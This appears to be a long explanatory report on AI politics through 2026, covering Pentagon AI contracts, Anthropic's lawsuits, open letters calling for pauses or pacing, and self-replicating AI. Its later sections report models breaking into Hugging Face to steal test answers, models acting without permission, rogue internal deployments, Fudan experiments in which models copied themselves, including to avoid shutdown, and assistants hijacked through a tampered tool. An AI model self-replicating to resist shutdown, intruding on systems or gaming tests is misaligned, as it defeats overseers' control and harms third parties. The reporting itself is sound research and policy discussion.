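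The deal angered some of OpenAI's employees and customers, and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March the company added terms that prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought by the government, which was Amodei's main example. It left the weapons clause unchanged.

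Google staff tried again in April, when they learned that the company was negotiating to put its Gemini models on classified networks. More than 580 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse the work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) published parts of the letter on 27 April. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

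These employees wanted Google to refuse all classified work, a demand much closer to the one made in 2018. Classified networks are air-gapped, or physically disconnected from outside networks, so Google can't see what the Pentagon asks its models to do. The employees therefore concluded that a limit on particular uses was worthless if nobody at Google could check it, and that only staying off those networks would ensure that Google's models weren't used for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

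The terms gave them more reason to worry. Google's agreement states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording does not legally bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said Google must adjust its safety filters if they block something lawful that the government wants to do. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful". The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes a statement in which Google said it was proud to support national security.

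Google did withdraw from one weapons project in February, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones. The decision followed an internal ethics review, though Google officially cited a lack of resources. The company was apparently still unwilling to build a weapon's controls, but was willing to supply a general-purpose model to people who might use it for the same job.

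### Why the employees had less power

In 2018 Google had little to lose by giving in, since Maven was worth only a few million dollars to it, and it badly wanted to keep its engineers. By 2026 technology companies were cutting staff and hoped AI would replace some of those who remained. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, said the company had also learned from that protest. It had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. Some employees did not know about the April letter. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, a quarter of the number in 2018.

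The Pentagon also had more suppliers to choose from. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their technology on classified networks for "any lawful use". A company that refused could expect rivals to take its place, and might also fear punishment after what had happened to Anthropic. Google had faced no comparable threat when it dropped Maven.

Anthropic also had some bargaining power, because the Pentagon found Claude hard to replace. Palantir's Maven system, part of the programme that Google's employees had refused to work on in 2018, used Claude to sort through intelligence. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth ordered the phase-out, and people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military went on using Claude in operations against Iran for months. The Pentagon missed its August deadline and did not say that it had stopped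 using Anthropic's products until 5 October, seven months after the order.

### The court cases

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation made under the second law, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports.

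Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) described the government's record as "slim". National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that the whole justification was a four-page memo. Most of the memo's technical case rested on Anthropic still being able to access its models after delivering them, a claim the government later abandoned. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, denied it a fair hearing, and exceeded their authority under a law meant to stop sabotage. But MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she agreed the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

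The Washington court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that the second law, passed in 2018, doesn't require a bad motive, and did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had none. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude would interfere with its work. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

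The majority's reasoning could apply to every major AI company, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon has a similar reason for concern about a company that keeps control of its safety filters, as OpenAI said it would. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but other federal agencies may still use it.

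Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The administration was still dealing with Anthropic on other matters, and on 3 December its officials met the company, Google, OpenAI and others to discuss how to carry out a government accord on AI safety controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of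 AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

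## Calls to pause, prohibit or pace advanced AI, 2023–2026

The employees who opposed military contracts objected to particular customers and uses. In the same years, many researchers signed public statements about the development of AI itself, whoever used it. The four best known came out between March 2023 and July 2026. The signers of the last worked for frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models.

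| Text | What the signers asked for | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 people, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk | No lab announced a pause |
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | The world should give priority to reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Governments discussed catastrophic risks at a summit that November |
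| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it | 134,015 people, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many public figures | No government has adopted the prohibition |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government should support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research | More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

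### The pause letter

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT had made such models famous. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that independent experts could audit.

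The signers warned of several risks, including propaganda, lost jobs and the "loss of control of our civilization". They also cited OpenAI's statement that developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models, and argued that this point had come.

The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. It said the limit applied to models "larger than GPT-4", but OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size secret, so a rival could not have known whether it was complying. Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, similarly complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The biologists of 1974 had avoided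 this problem by naming particular experiments.

The signers argued that a pause was possible because society had already held back other technologies, such as human cloning and inheritable changes to human genes. Companies had little money at stake in either, whereas in 2023 Microsoft and Google were rebuilding their main products around language models.

Some critics doubted the signers' motives. Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the pause was aimed mainly at OpenAI and would give its competitors, several of which employed signers, time to catch up. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, and his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. He launched his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. But Bengio and Russell had no competing company,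 and a signer with a selfish motive may still be giving good advice.

PC Gamer also cited a report that several signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and Chinese president Xi Jinping. The institute then began verifying each new signer.

The day after the letter became public, Fortune (2023) had obtained no comment on it from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google. In April Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical nuance and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. If so, six months without training would have hurt OpenAI less than Spinellis supposed.

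### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton and Bengio, two of the three leading figures in deep learning, came to fear their own field's success in early 2023. Hinton, then 75, left Google, partly because of his age. He had not signed the pause letter. Metz reported at the start of May, in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, that Hinton wanted to speak freely about the harm AI could do. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023). Discussing whether machines could outdo people, he said in the same interview, "I have suddenly switched my views."

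Hinton gave his reasons at a conference that week, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain. But language models, with far fewer connections than a brain, seemed to contain a thousand times as much knowledge as any person. He thought this was partly because many copies of one network can each learn from different data and then combine the changes to their connections, so every copy gains what the others learned. By contrast, a physicist has to explain quantum mechanics to other people slowly, in words.

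This applies more to how companies train models than to how the public uses them. The copies of a model that answer people's questions generally keep their connections fixed, so they don't learn from one another's conversations.

Hinton's fear about losing control was close to Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence. He expected that someone would let machines set their own subgoals, and that a machine would quickly find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". A machine that had read everything Machiavelli wrote could manipulate people into acting for it, so it would not need robots. Hinton had no solution. He thought it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect anyone to do so, since companies and countries were competing. His one hope was that they would cooperate because a takeover by machines would be equally bad for all of them.

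Bengio signed the pause letter and explained his thinking in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read Russell's 2019 book on the control of AI before it came out and had understood the argument "intellectually", but had gone on with his work, "somehow looking the other way". At the time he believed, like most of his colleagues, that human-level AI was decades or centuries away and that nobody could design safety measures for machines so different from those in the laboratory. Andrew Ng had given much the same reasons in 2015 for his lack of interest in the subject.

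When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing and data. He had expected progress in reasoning to need new ideas, and was working on some himself. His estimate for human-level AI fell to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He also noticed that programmers could easily turn a chatbot into an agent that pursues goals on the Internet, as the experimental program AutoGPT had shown. After reading more about safety, he concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

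Bengio thought psychology had kept him from seeing this earlier. Researchers like to believe that their work is good for the world, and he found it painful to consider that his might not be. He wrote that he often thought of his 20-month-old grandchild, and that some days he wished he could brush his fears away. He warned that such feelings could bias him too, and asked both sides to be less certain.

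Both men changed their minds because of how well the models worked, not because of an accident. The models' performance is good evidence that human-level AI was closer than they had thought, but weaker evidence that people would be unable to control it. On the question of control, both men relied largely on arguments that Bostrom and Russell had made years before.

### A milder letter and a shorter one

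In April 2023, nineteen past and present leaders of AAAI published a letter offering what they called a balanced perspective. The signers included Eric Horvitz, Bart Selman, Thomas Dietterich, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell, who had all sat on the 2009 panel. The letter began with the benefits of AI, such as cancer screening and predicting the structure of proteins. The dangers it listed were errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, criminal misuse and effects on jobs. It did not mention extinction, loss of control or a pause.

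The AAAI leaders wanted more research on safety and on the short-term and longer-term effects of AI. They asked governments to regulate particular applications and to pay for academic research on large models, and asked companies to give universities access to theirs. This would have helped outsiders check how safe the models were, and would also have benefited the university researchers who made up much of the group. Someone who shared Bengio's new estimate could object that the letter contained no plan for systems that improve faster than safety research.

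On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that did not say what to do about AI. Its signers held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signers Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of three leading companies, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. It notes that no leaders of Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed.

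The headline of the press release put the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war". The signers had said only that both risks deserve priority, which a person can believe while thinking one much less likely than the other. The statement contained no request to anyone in particular, so Altman could sign it and keep building larger models without breaking a promise. It was valuable as evidence of opinion, because after May 2023 nobody could plausibly claim that only outsiders feared extinction.

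Governments had begun to pay attention to AI's risks. The letters probably contributed, though ChatGPT had made AI a political subject without them. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. At a summit in Britain the following month, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

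### Present harms and who benefits

The pause letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots" among its evidence that AI poses serious risks. Four of its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days. "Stochastic Parrots" argued that language models put together likely sequences of words without understanding them, and can reproduce prejudice in the text they learn from. Gebru had lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper.

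*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, said that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from what people and companies do with it. It said companies were taking other people's work to train their models, exploiting low-paid workers and flooding the Internet with synthetic text and images. It argued that calling the software a powerful digital mind made the companies' choices harder to see. If a landlord's program turns away black tenants, for instance, the landlord and the supplier are to blame, but talk of minds beyond anyone's control gives both an excuse. The statement called on regulators to require transparency, hold companies accountable and protect workers.

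Critics also suspected that the people giving the warnings benefited from them. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted a set of priorities that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute, and that some people did not have the privilege of ignoring present harms. When the heads of AI companies signed the statement on extinction two months later, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. Warning that a product could end humanity also implies that it is very powerful, and companies benefit if investors believe that.

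Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that governments had to address both current misinformation and the danger from later systems. Bengio makes a similar point in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, where he recalls discussing discrimination and the concentration of power as harms of AI. The two groups of 2023 also wanted some of the same laws. The pause letter's signers had asked for labels on synthetic media and for liability when AI causes harm, and Gebru and her colleagues acknowledged the overlap. A company can also be to blame for a system it can't control, because it chose to build that system.

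These replies do not answer the practical objection that a law against hypothetical machines might crowd out one against existing discrimination, because politicians have limited time. Psychologists have since tested whether warnings about extinction have that effect.

The suspicion about marketing is harder to test, but it fits Altman, who had a product to sell, better than Hinton, who had given up his position at Google in order to speak. In July 2026 Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed "Pacing the Frontier", answered the charge in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*. He knew some of the other signers and believed they were sincere, and he thought some people looked for hidden motives because the alternative was too disturbing. However, he can vouch only for the people he knows, and a company may still profit from its employees' sincere warnings.

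### The Munk debate

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark publicly debated LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, in Toronto on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The Hub, a Canadian news site, interviewed all four beforehand. LeCun had shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, but he had not changed his mind about the threat as they had. That month he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

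LeCun thought language models were the wrong kind of machine to fear, because they learn almost entirely from text, which leaves out most of what a child or a cat knows about how objects behave, and they write one word after another without a plan. In talks that year he supported this with a calculation. If each new word has a probability *e* of taking an answer off course, and the model can never recover, the chance that an answer of *n* words is still on course is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of 1 per cent, this is about 37 per cent after 100 words and less than 1 per cent after 500. On this argument, a language model couldn't carry out a long plan, including one to take over the world.

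He expected human-level AI to need a different design, in which engineers give the machine objectives and build in limits it can't override. They would start with something about as clever as a rat and correct it as they went, as engineers had gradually made jet engines safe. He also expected that if a design turned out to be dangerous, nobody would build it.

The calculation was a fair description of how early models went wrong in long answers, but it holds only if errors are permanent. A model that checks its work can correct them, and AI agents now complete tasks that require many thousands of words of reasoning and code. Bengio's example of AutoGPT had already suggested that people would try to add planning to language models instead of waiting for a new design.

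LeCun's confidence in engineers doesn't depend on the calculation and is harder to refute. Bengio and Tegmark were asking what would happen if people failed to make advanced AI safe, while LeCun was predicting that people would succeed, so both sides could be right. Whether LeCun's prediction holds depends mainly on whether competing companies will hold back an unsafe design when a rival might release one first.

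Melanie Mitchell considered the scenarios themselves speculation, without the kind of evidence that scientists have for asteroids or nuclear weapons. Many of them involve a machine that can outwit everyone but can't see that its makers didn't want what it was doing. She also expected people to notice and intervene. Like Gebru, she thought that talk of an existential threat was harmful because it misled the public about what AI could do and drew attention away from misinformation and bias.

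The usual reply to her second point is that a machine may understand its makers perfectly and still pursue something else, as Bostrom had argued. By 2026 there was some evidence for this. In July, OpenAI models broke into the company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, though they could presumably have predicted, if asked, that their makers would object. Bengio answered the objection about lack of evidence by recalling a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 per cent and thought it cautious to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it cautious to assume it would happen and prepare. Bengio argued that scientists shouldn't claim more than they can support, but that people making decisions can't always wait for proof.

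Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) reports that only 3 per cent did. The swing favoured LeCun and Mitchell, so they won under the rules, although most of the audience still disagreed with them. The voting system had failed on the night and people had to vote by email, so a change this small may only reflect who replied.

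### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute made another appeal on 22 October 2025, this time for a prohibition with no end date. The signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could develop it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters who agree on little else. They include Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; evangelical leaders; a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Prince Harry. Among AI researchers, Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, though all three had signed the statement on extinction. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures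 by the end of the month, and the total has since doubled. These totals show how widely the demand appeals to the public, but they are weak evidence of what AI researchers think.

Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only required adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers consider dangerous. In practice it could last a very long time, because AI researchers had disagreed about superintelligence for decades, and it is hard to see how they could reach a consensus on the safety of a machine that nobody was allowed to build. Supporters can answthat regulators already require the makers of medicines and reactors to show that their products are safe before they are used. But a drug company can test a new drug on a few volunteers, while Bostrom argued that a superintelligence might behave well in tests even if it was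 dangerous.

A prohibition also needs a limit that inspectors can check. Developers often don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so a government would have to restrict something measurable before training, such as computing power. That restriction would also block some harmless systems.

The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. Of those polled, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo. Tegmark summed this up by saying that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, because the other 95 per cent included people with no opinion, and those who rejected the status quo may have wanted quite different things.

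### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

The fourth text appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, and Willison counted 1,324 in early August.

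The signers worried about automated AI research, in which AI systems develop the next ones. This is I. J. Good's old idea of an intelligence explosion, which companies now plan for. In June Anthropic had disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code. The signers wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating the research itself, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

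They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately ..." automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down, or any government to require a slowdown. The tools would give people the option of slowing down later.

People with very different views could therefore sign. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the launch-day list, preserves signatories' comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban might soon be necessary.

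The signers did not specify the tools. In his commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the request, mentions one piece of research that could help. If a developer reports enough detail about a computation, someone else can repeat it and get exactly the same numbers. Inspectors could then rerun small samples of a data centre's work to check that it matched what the owner had declared. This would not reveal undeclared data centres.

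The signers were more senior than those in any earlier employee protest. They included Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. About a quarter of the first-day signers kept their names private. Andrew Trask, quoted by Mowshowitz, divided the signatures by the number of employees shown on LinkedIn and estimated that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These are minorities, though many employees who didn't sign work in sales or support and may never have considered the question. Musk's AI company was missing from the list.

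Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, thought the signers had been far too gentle. He objected to their opening remark that a better future was "not guaranteed", when experts were arguing over whether the chance of destroying civilisation was nearer 2 per cent or 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed about the danger but defended the wording, because blunter language would have lost signatures. Closing a bridge is also easier than halting AI development, because a city doesn't have to worry that a rival will open a more dangerous one.

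### Why no company wants to slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. When two companies can each race or slow down, a company that races wins the market if the other slows down and avoids losing to it if the other races. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both might prefer that they both slow down.

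Many signers described a slightly different problem, which game theorists call an assurance game. A company that expects the race to end in disaster for everyone, including itself, would rather slow down together with its rivals than beat them, and it races only because it can't be sure they would slow down too. This problem is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company will cheat on an agreement unless it faces a penalty. In an assurance game, reliable information about the other companies may be enough.

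This is why several signers valued the list itself. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies see that all the others also want to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, had a similar reason for signing and wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. But if some companies care mainly about winning, knowing that others want to slow down won't restrain them.

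The signers appealed to the US government because of two practical obstacles. Competitors that agree to slow development may break antitrust law, and they have no way to inspect one another. The companies want a neutral, government-backed body that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A company can evidently pause training on its own for a short time when it has a clear reason, though this is much less than a slowdown lasting years. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. Both were also said to be working on more powerful models.

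### Concentrated power and lost competition

In 2023 some academics worried more about who owned AI than about how fast it was developing. Murray quotes two researchers at the University of California, Irvine. Sameer Singh thought that concentrating power in a few companies made the technology much more dangerous, and Paul Dourish argued that market competition rewards the behaviour that the pause letter's signers complained about.

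Pacing could concentrate power further. An agency able to slow every developer would be very powerful, and the largest companies would probably help to write its rules. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier". Some signers shared these worries. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator. His colleague Brandon Houghton pointed out that if the rules covered only public models, companies could keep the strongest systems for themselves and a few others. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines agreed that many plans for a pause would centralise control, but he signed because he thought that governments improvising in a crisis would choose an even worse plan. His argument is a reason to start early, but it doesn't include a design that avoids centralising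 control.

The other fear was of losing to China. Axios noted that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closing the gap, and that roughly 40 per cent of the value of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. A country that slowed down alone could lose money and military advantage. The signers accepted this, so they asked for an international effort. Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had shown a desire to collaborate. Experts who spoke to Nolan suggested a deal like those on nuclear weapons, with inspections and limits on both sides. However, improvements in software are harder to count than missiles, and each country would have to let foreigners examine some of its most valuable secrets.

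### Reactions from companies and Washington

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition almost immediately, though neither had supported the pause letter. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic went a little further. It had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June, and now repeated that society needed the tools in order to prepare. The signers wanted the government to build the tools and did not yet ask the companies to give anything up. If the tools are ever built, however, a company that asked for them would find it awkward to refuse to use them.

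The day after the petition appeared, Altman said he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development. By then the administration had been restricting individual models for two months. It had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. These measures controlled who could use a finished model, but they did not stop a company from using it internally to develop the next one, which was the signers' concern.

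In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws put the responsibility back on the companies, calling on them in a joint statement to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). The federal accord on AI safety controls, which officials discussed with the companies in early December, gives rivals some common rules. But the July signers had asked for an international means of slowing research that China would also accept, which is harder to achieve.

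## Software that spreads beyond its makers' control

For most of the period since 2000, researchers discussed runaway software much less than superintelligence or autonomous weapons. The AAAI panel of 2009 expected criminals to give viruses the ability to learn, and Markoff's article about the panel compared worms to cockroaches, but nobody organised a letter or a campaign about such software. In October 2026 more than 400 scientists signed a letter asking companies to disconnect some of their AI models from the Internet. By then researchers were no longer worried only about criminals, because companies' own models had broken into other organisations' computers without being told to.

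### From a criminal's tool to a system acting alone

In February 2018, 26 researchers from 14 institutions published a roughly 100-page report on malicious uses of AI. According to Infostart's *Meglepő veszélyt rejt magában a mesterséges intelligencia* (2018), the researchers expected attacks to become cheaper over the next five years because AI could replace some of the labour and expertise that attackers need. They were considering attacks by authoritarian states, criminals and individuals acting alone, so a person would still choose the victim.

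Many security experts held the same view in September 2025. The Spokesman-Review's *Artificial intelligence ushers in a golden age of hacking, experts say* describes an attack in which hackers tampered with a popular programming tool so that the AI assistants on victims' computers would search for passwords and other secrets. The hackers had decided what the assistants should look for, and more than 1,000 machines sent information back.

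AI companies had meanwhile begun to worry about models that could copy themselves and keep running without permission. Futurism's *AI Models Could Be Able to “Replicate and Survive in the Wild”* quotes an April 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed that models would be able to do this "anywhere from 2025 to 2028". His guess leaves open whether they would do it without instructions.

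In May 2026 the evaluation group METR addressed both questions in a report on how four leading companies use unreleased models internally. The podcast host Robert Wiblin summarised its conclusion by saying that models now had "the means, the motive, and the opportunity" to run small rogue deployments, pursuing goals their company might oppose. Two months later, the public learned of a real case in which models had acted against their company's wishes.

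### The red lines of 2024 and 2025

A group of Chinese and Western researchers had tried to set a limit before any of this happened, when they met in Beijing in March 2024 for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) names the founders of the series as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. The participants agreed on several "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without a person's explicit approval and help. The others concerned AI systems seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving their makers.

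*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) restates part of this limit slightly differently: it describes a call for a rule that no system should be "allowed" to improve itself without approval. The difference between "able" and "allowed" matters a great deal for copying. Testers can check a limit on ability before a company releases a model, but any capable model that can run commands and reach its own files may already have crossed it. A model crosses a limit on permission only by copying itself without approval, and inspectors may find out too late.

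The next appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, had much broader support. It was timed for the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and more than 200 people signed it. CoinGeek counted ten Nobel Prize winners and eight former heads of state and ministers among them, as well as more than 70 supporting organisations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The call's own list, *Individual Signatories*, also includes people from outside research and politics, such as a security expert at Santander bank.

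The signers wanted governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Jackson (2025), in *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, explains that they gave examples of uses and behaviours that governments might prohibit. One of the behaviours was self-replication without human intervention. The signers suggested ways of reaching an agreement but did not draft the rules. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed, but Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Amodei did not. As of early December 2026, governments had made no such agreement.

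### The Fudan experiments

A red line on self-replication is useful only if people can tell whether a system has crossed it, and researchers have disagreed about whether any has. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all treated self-replication as one of the most serious risks in their safety guidelines. By late 2024, OpenAI and Google had reported that their models could do only parts of it. But four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two weaker models could already complete the whole process (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*).

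The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Anyone can download these models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. This mattered because a model such as OpenAI's normally runs only on the company's servers and can't reach its own weights. The researchers connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, and told it to replicate itself there. The model had to work out which files it consisted of, start a second copy and check that the copy responded. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five. With so few trials, Llama's true success rate could easily be anywhere between 20 and 80 per cent.

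Neither model ever refused. In one failed trial, a model identified another program as possibly blocking its copy, then shut down the program it was itself running on. A system with a drive to survive would be unlikely to make that mistake. The researchers also reported that a model could copy itself to avoid being switched off, but they had added code instructing it to do so when someone tried to shut it down.

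In March 2025 the team published a larger study of 32 models, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). Each model had to copy itself into a separate virtual computer, and eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good home computer. The highest success rate was 70 per cent, lower than Qwen's 90 per cent in the first study, where the copy could stay on the same machine. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to do better. The correlation was 0.69, so those scores statistically accounted for about half of the variation.

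The researchers had already done much of the hard work by putting the login details in the instruction, providing free computing power and keeping the model's files in one folder. They did leave out some of the software the copy needed, to see whether the models would notice. But software could already copy files and start programs in 1988, as the Morris worm showed. An AI system spreading on its own would have to get into computers without their owners' permission, find enough processing power there and avoid removal.

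Pan and colleagues have a good answer to part of this criticism. OpenAI and Google had tested separate tasks, such as installing somebody else's model, and had not published enough about their software for outsiders to repeat the tests. The Fudan team tested the whole process and described its methods in detail. It also reported cases in which a model working on another task learned that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without being explicitly told to. These cases come closer to what people fear, though a successful case shows only that the behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

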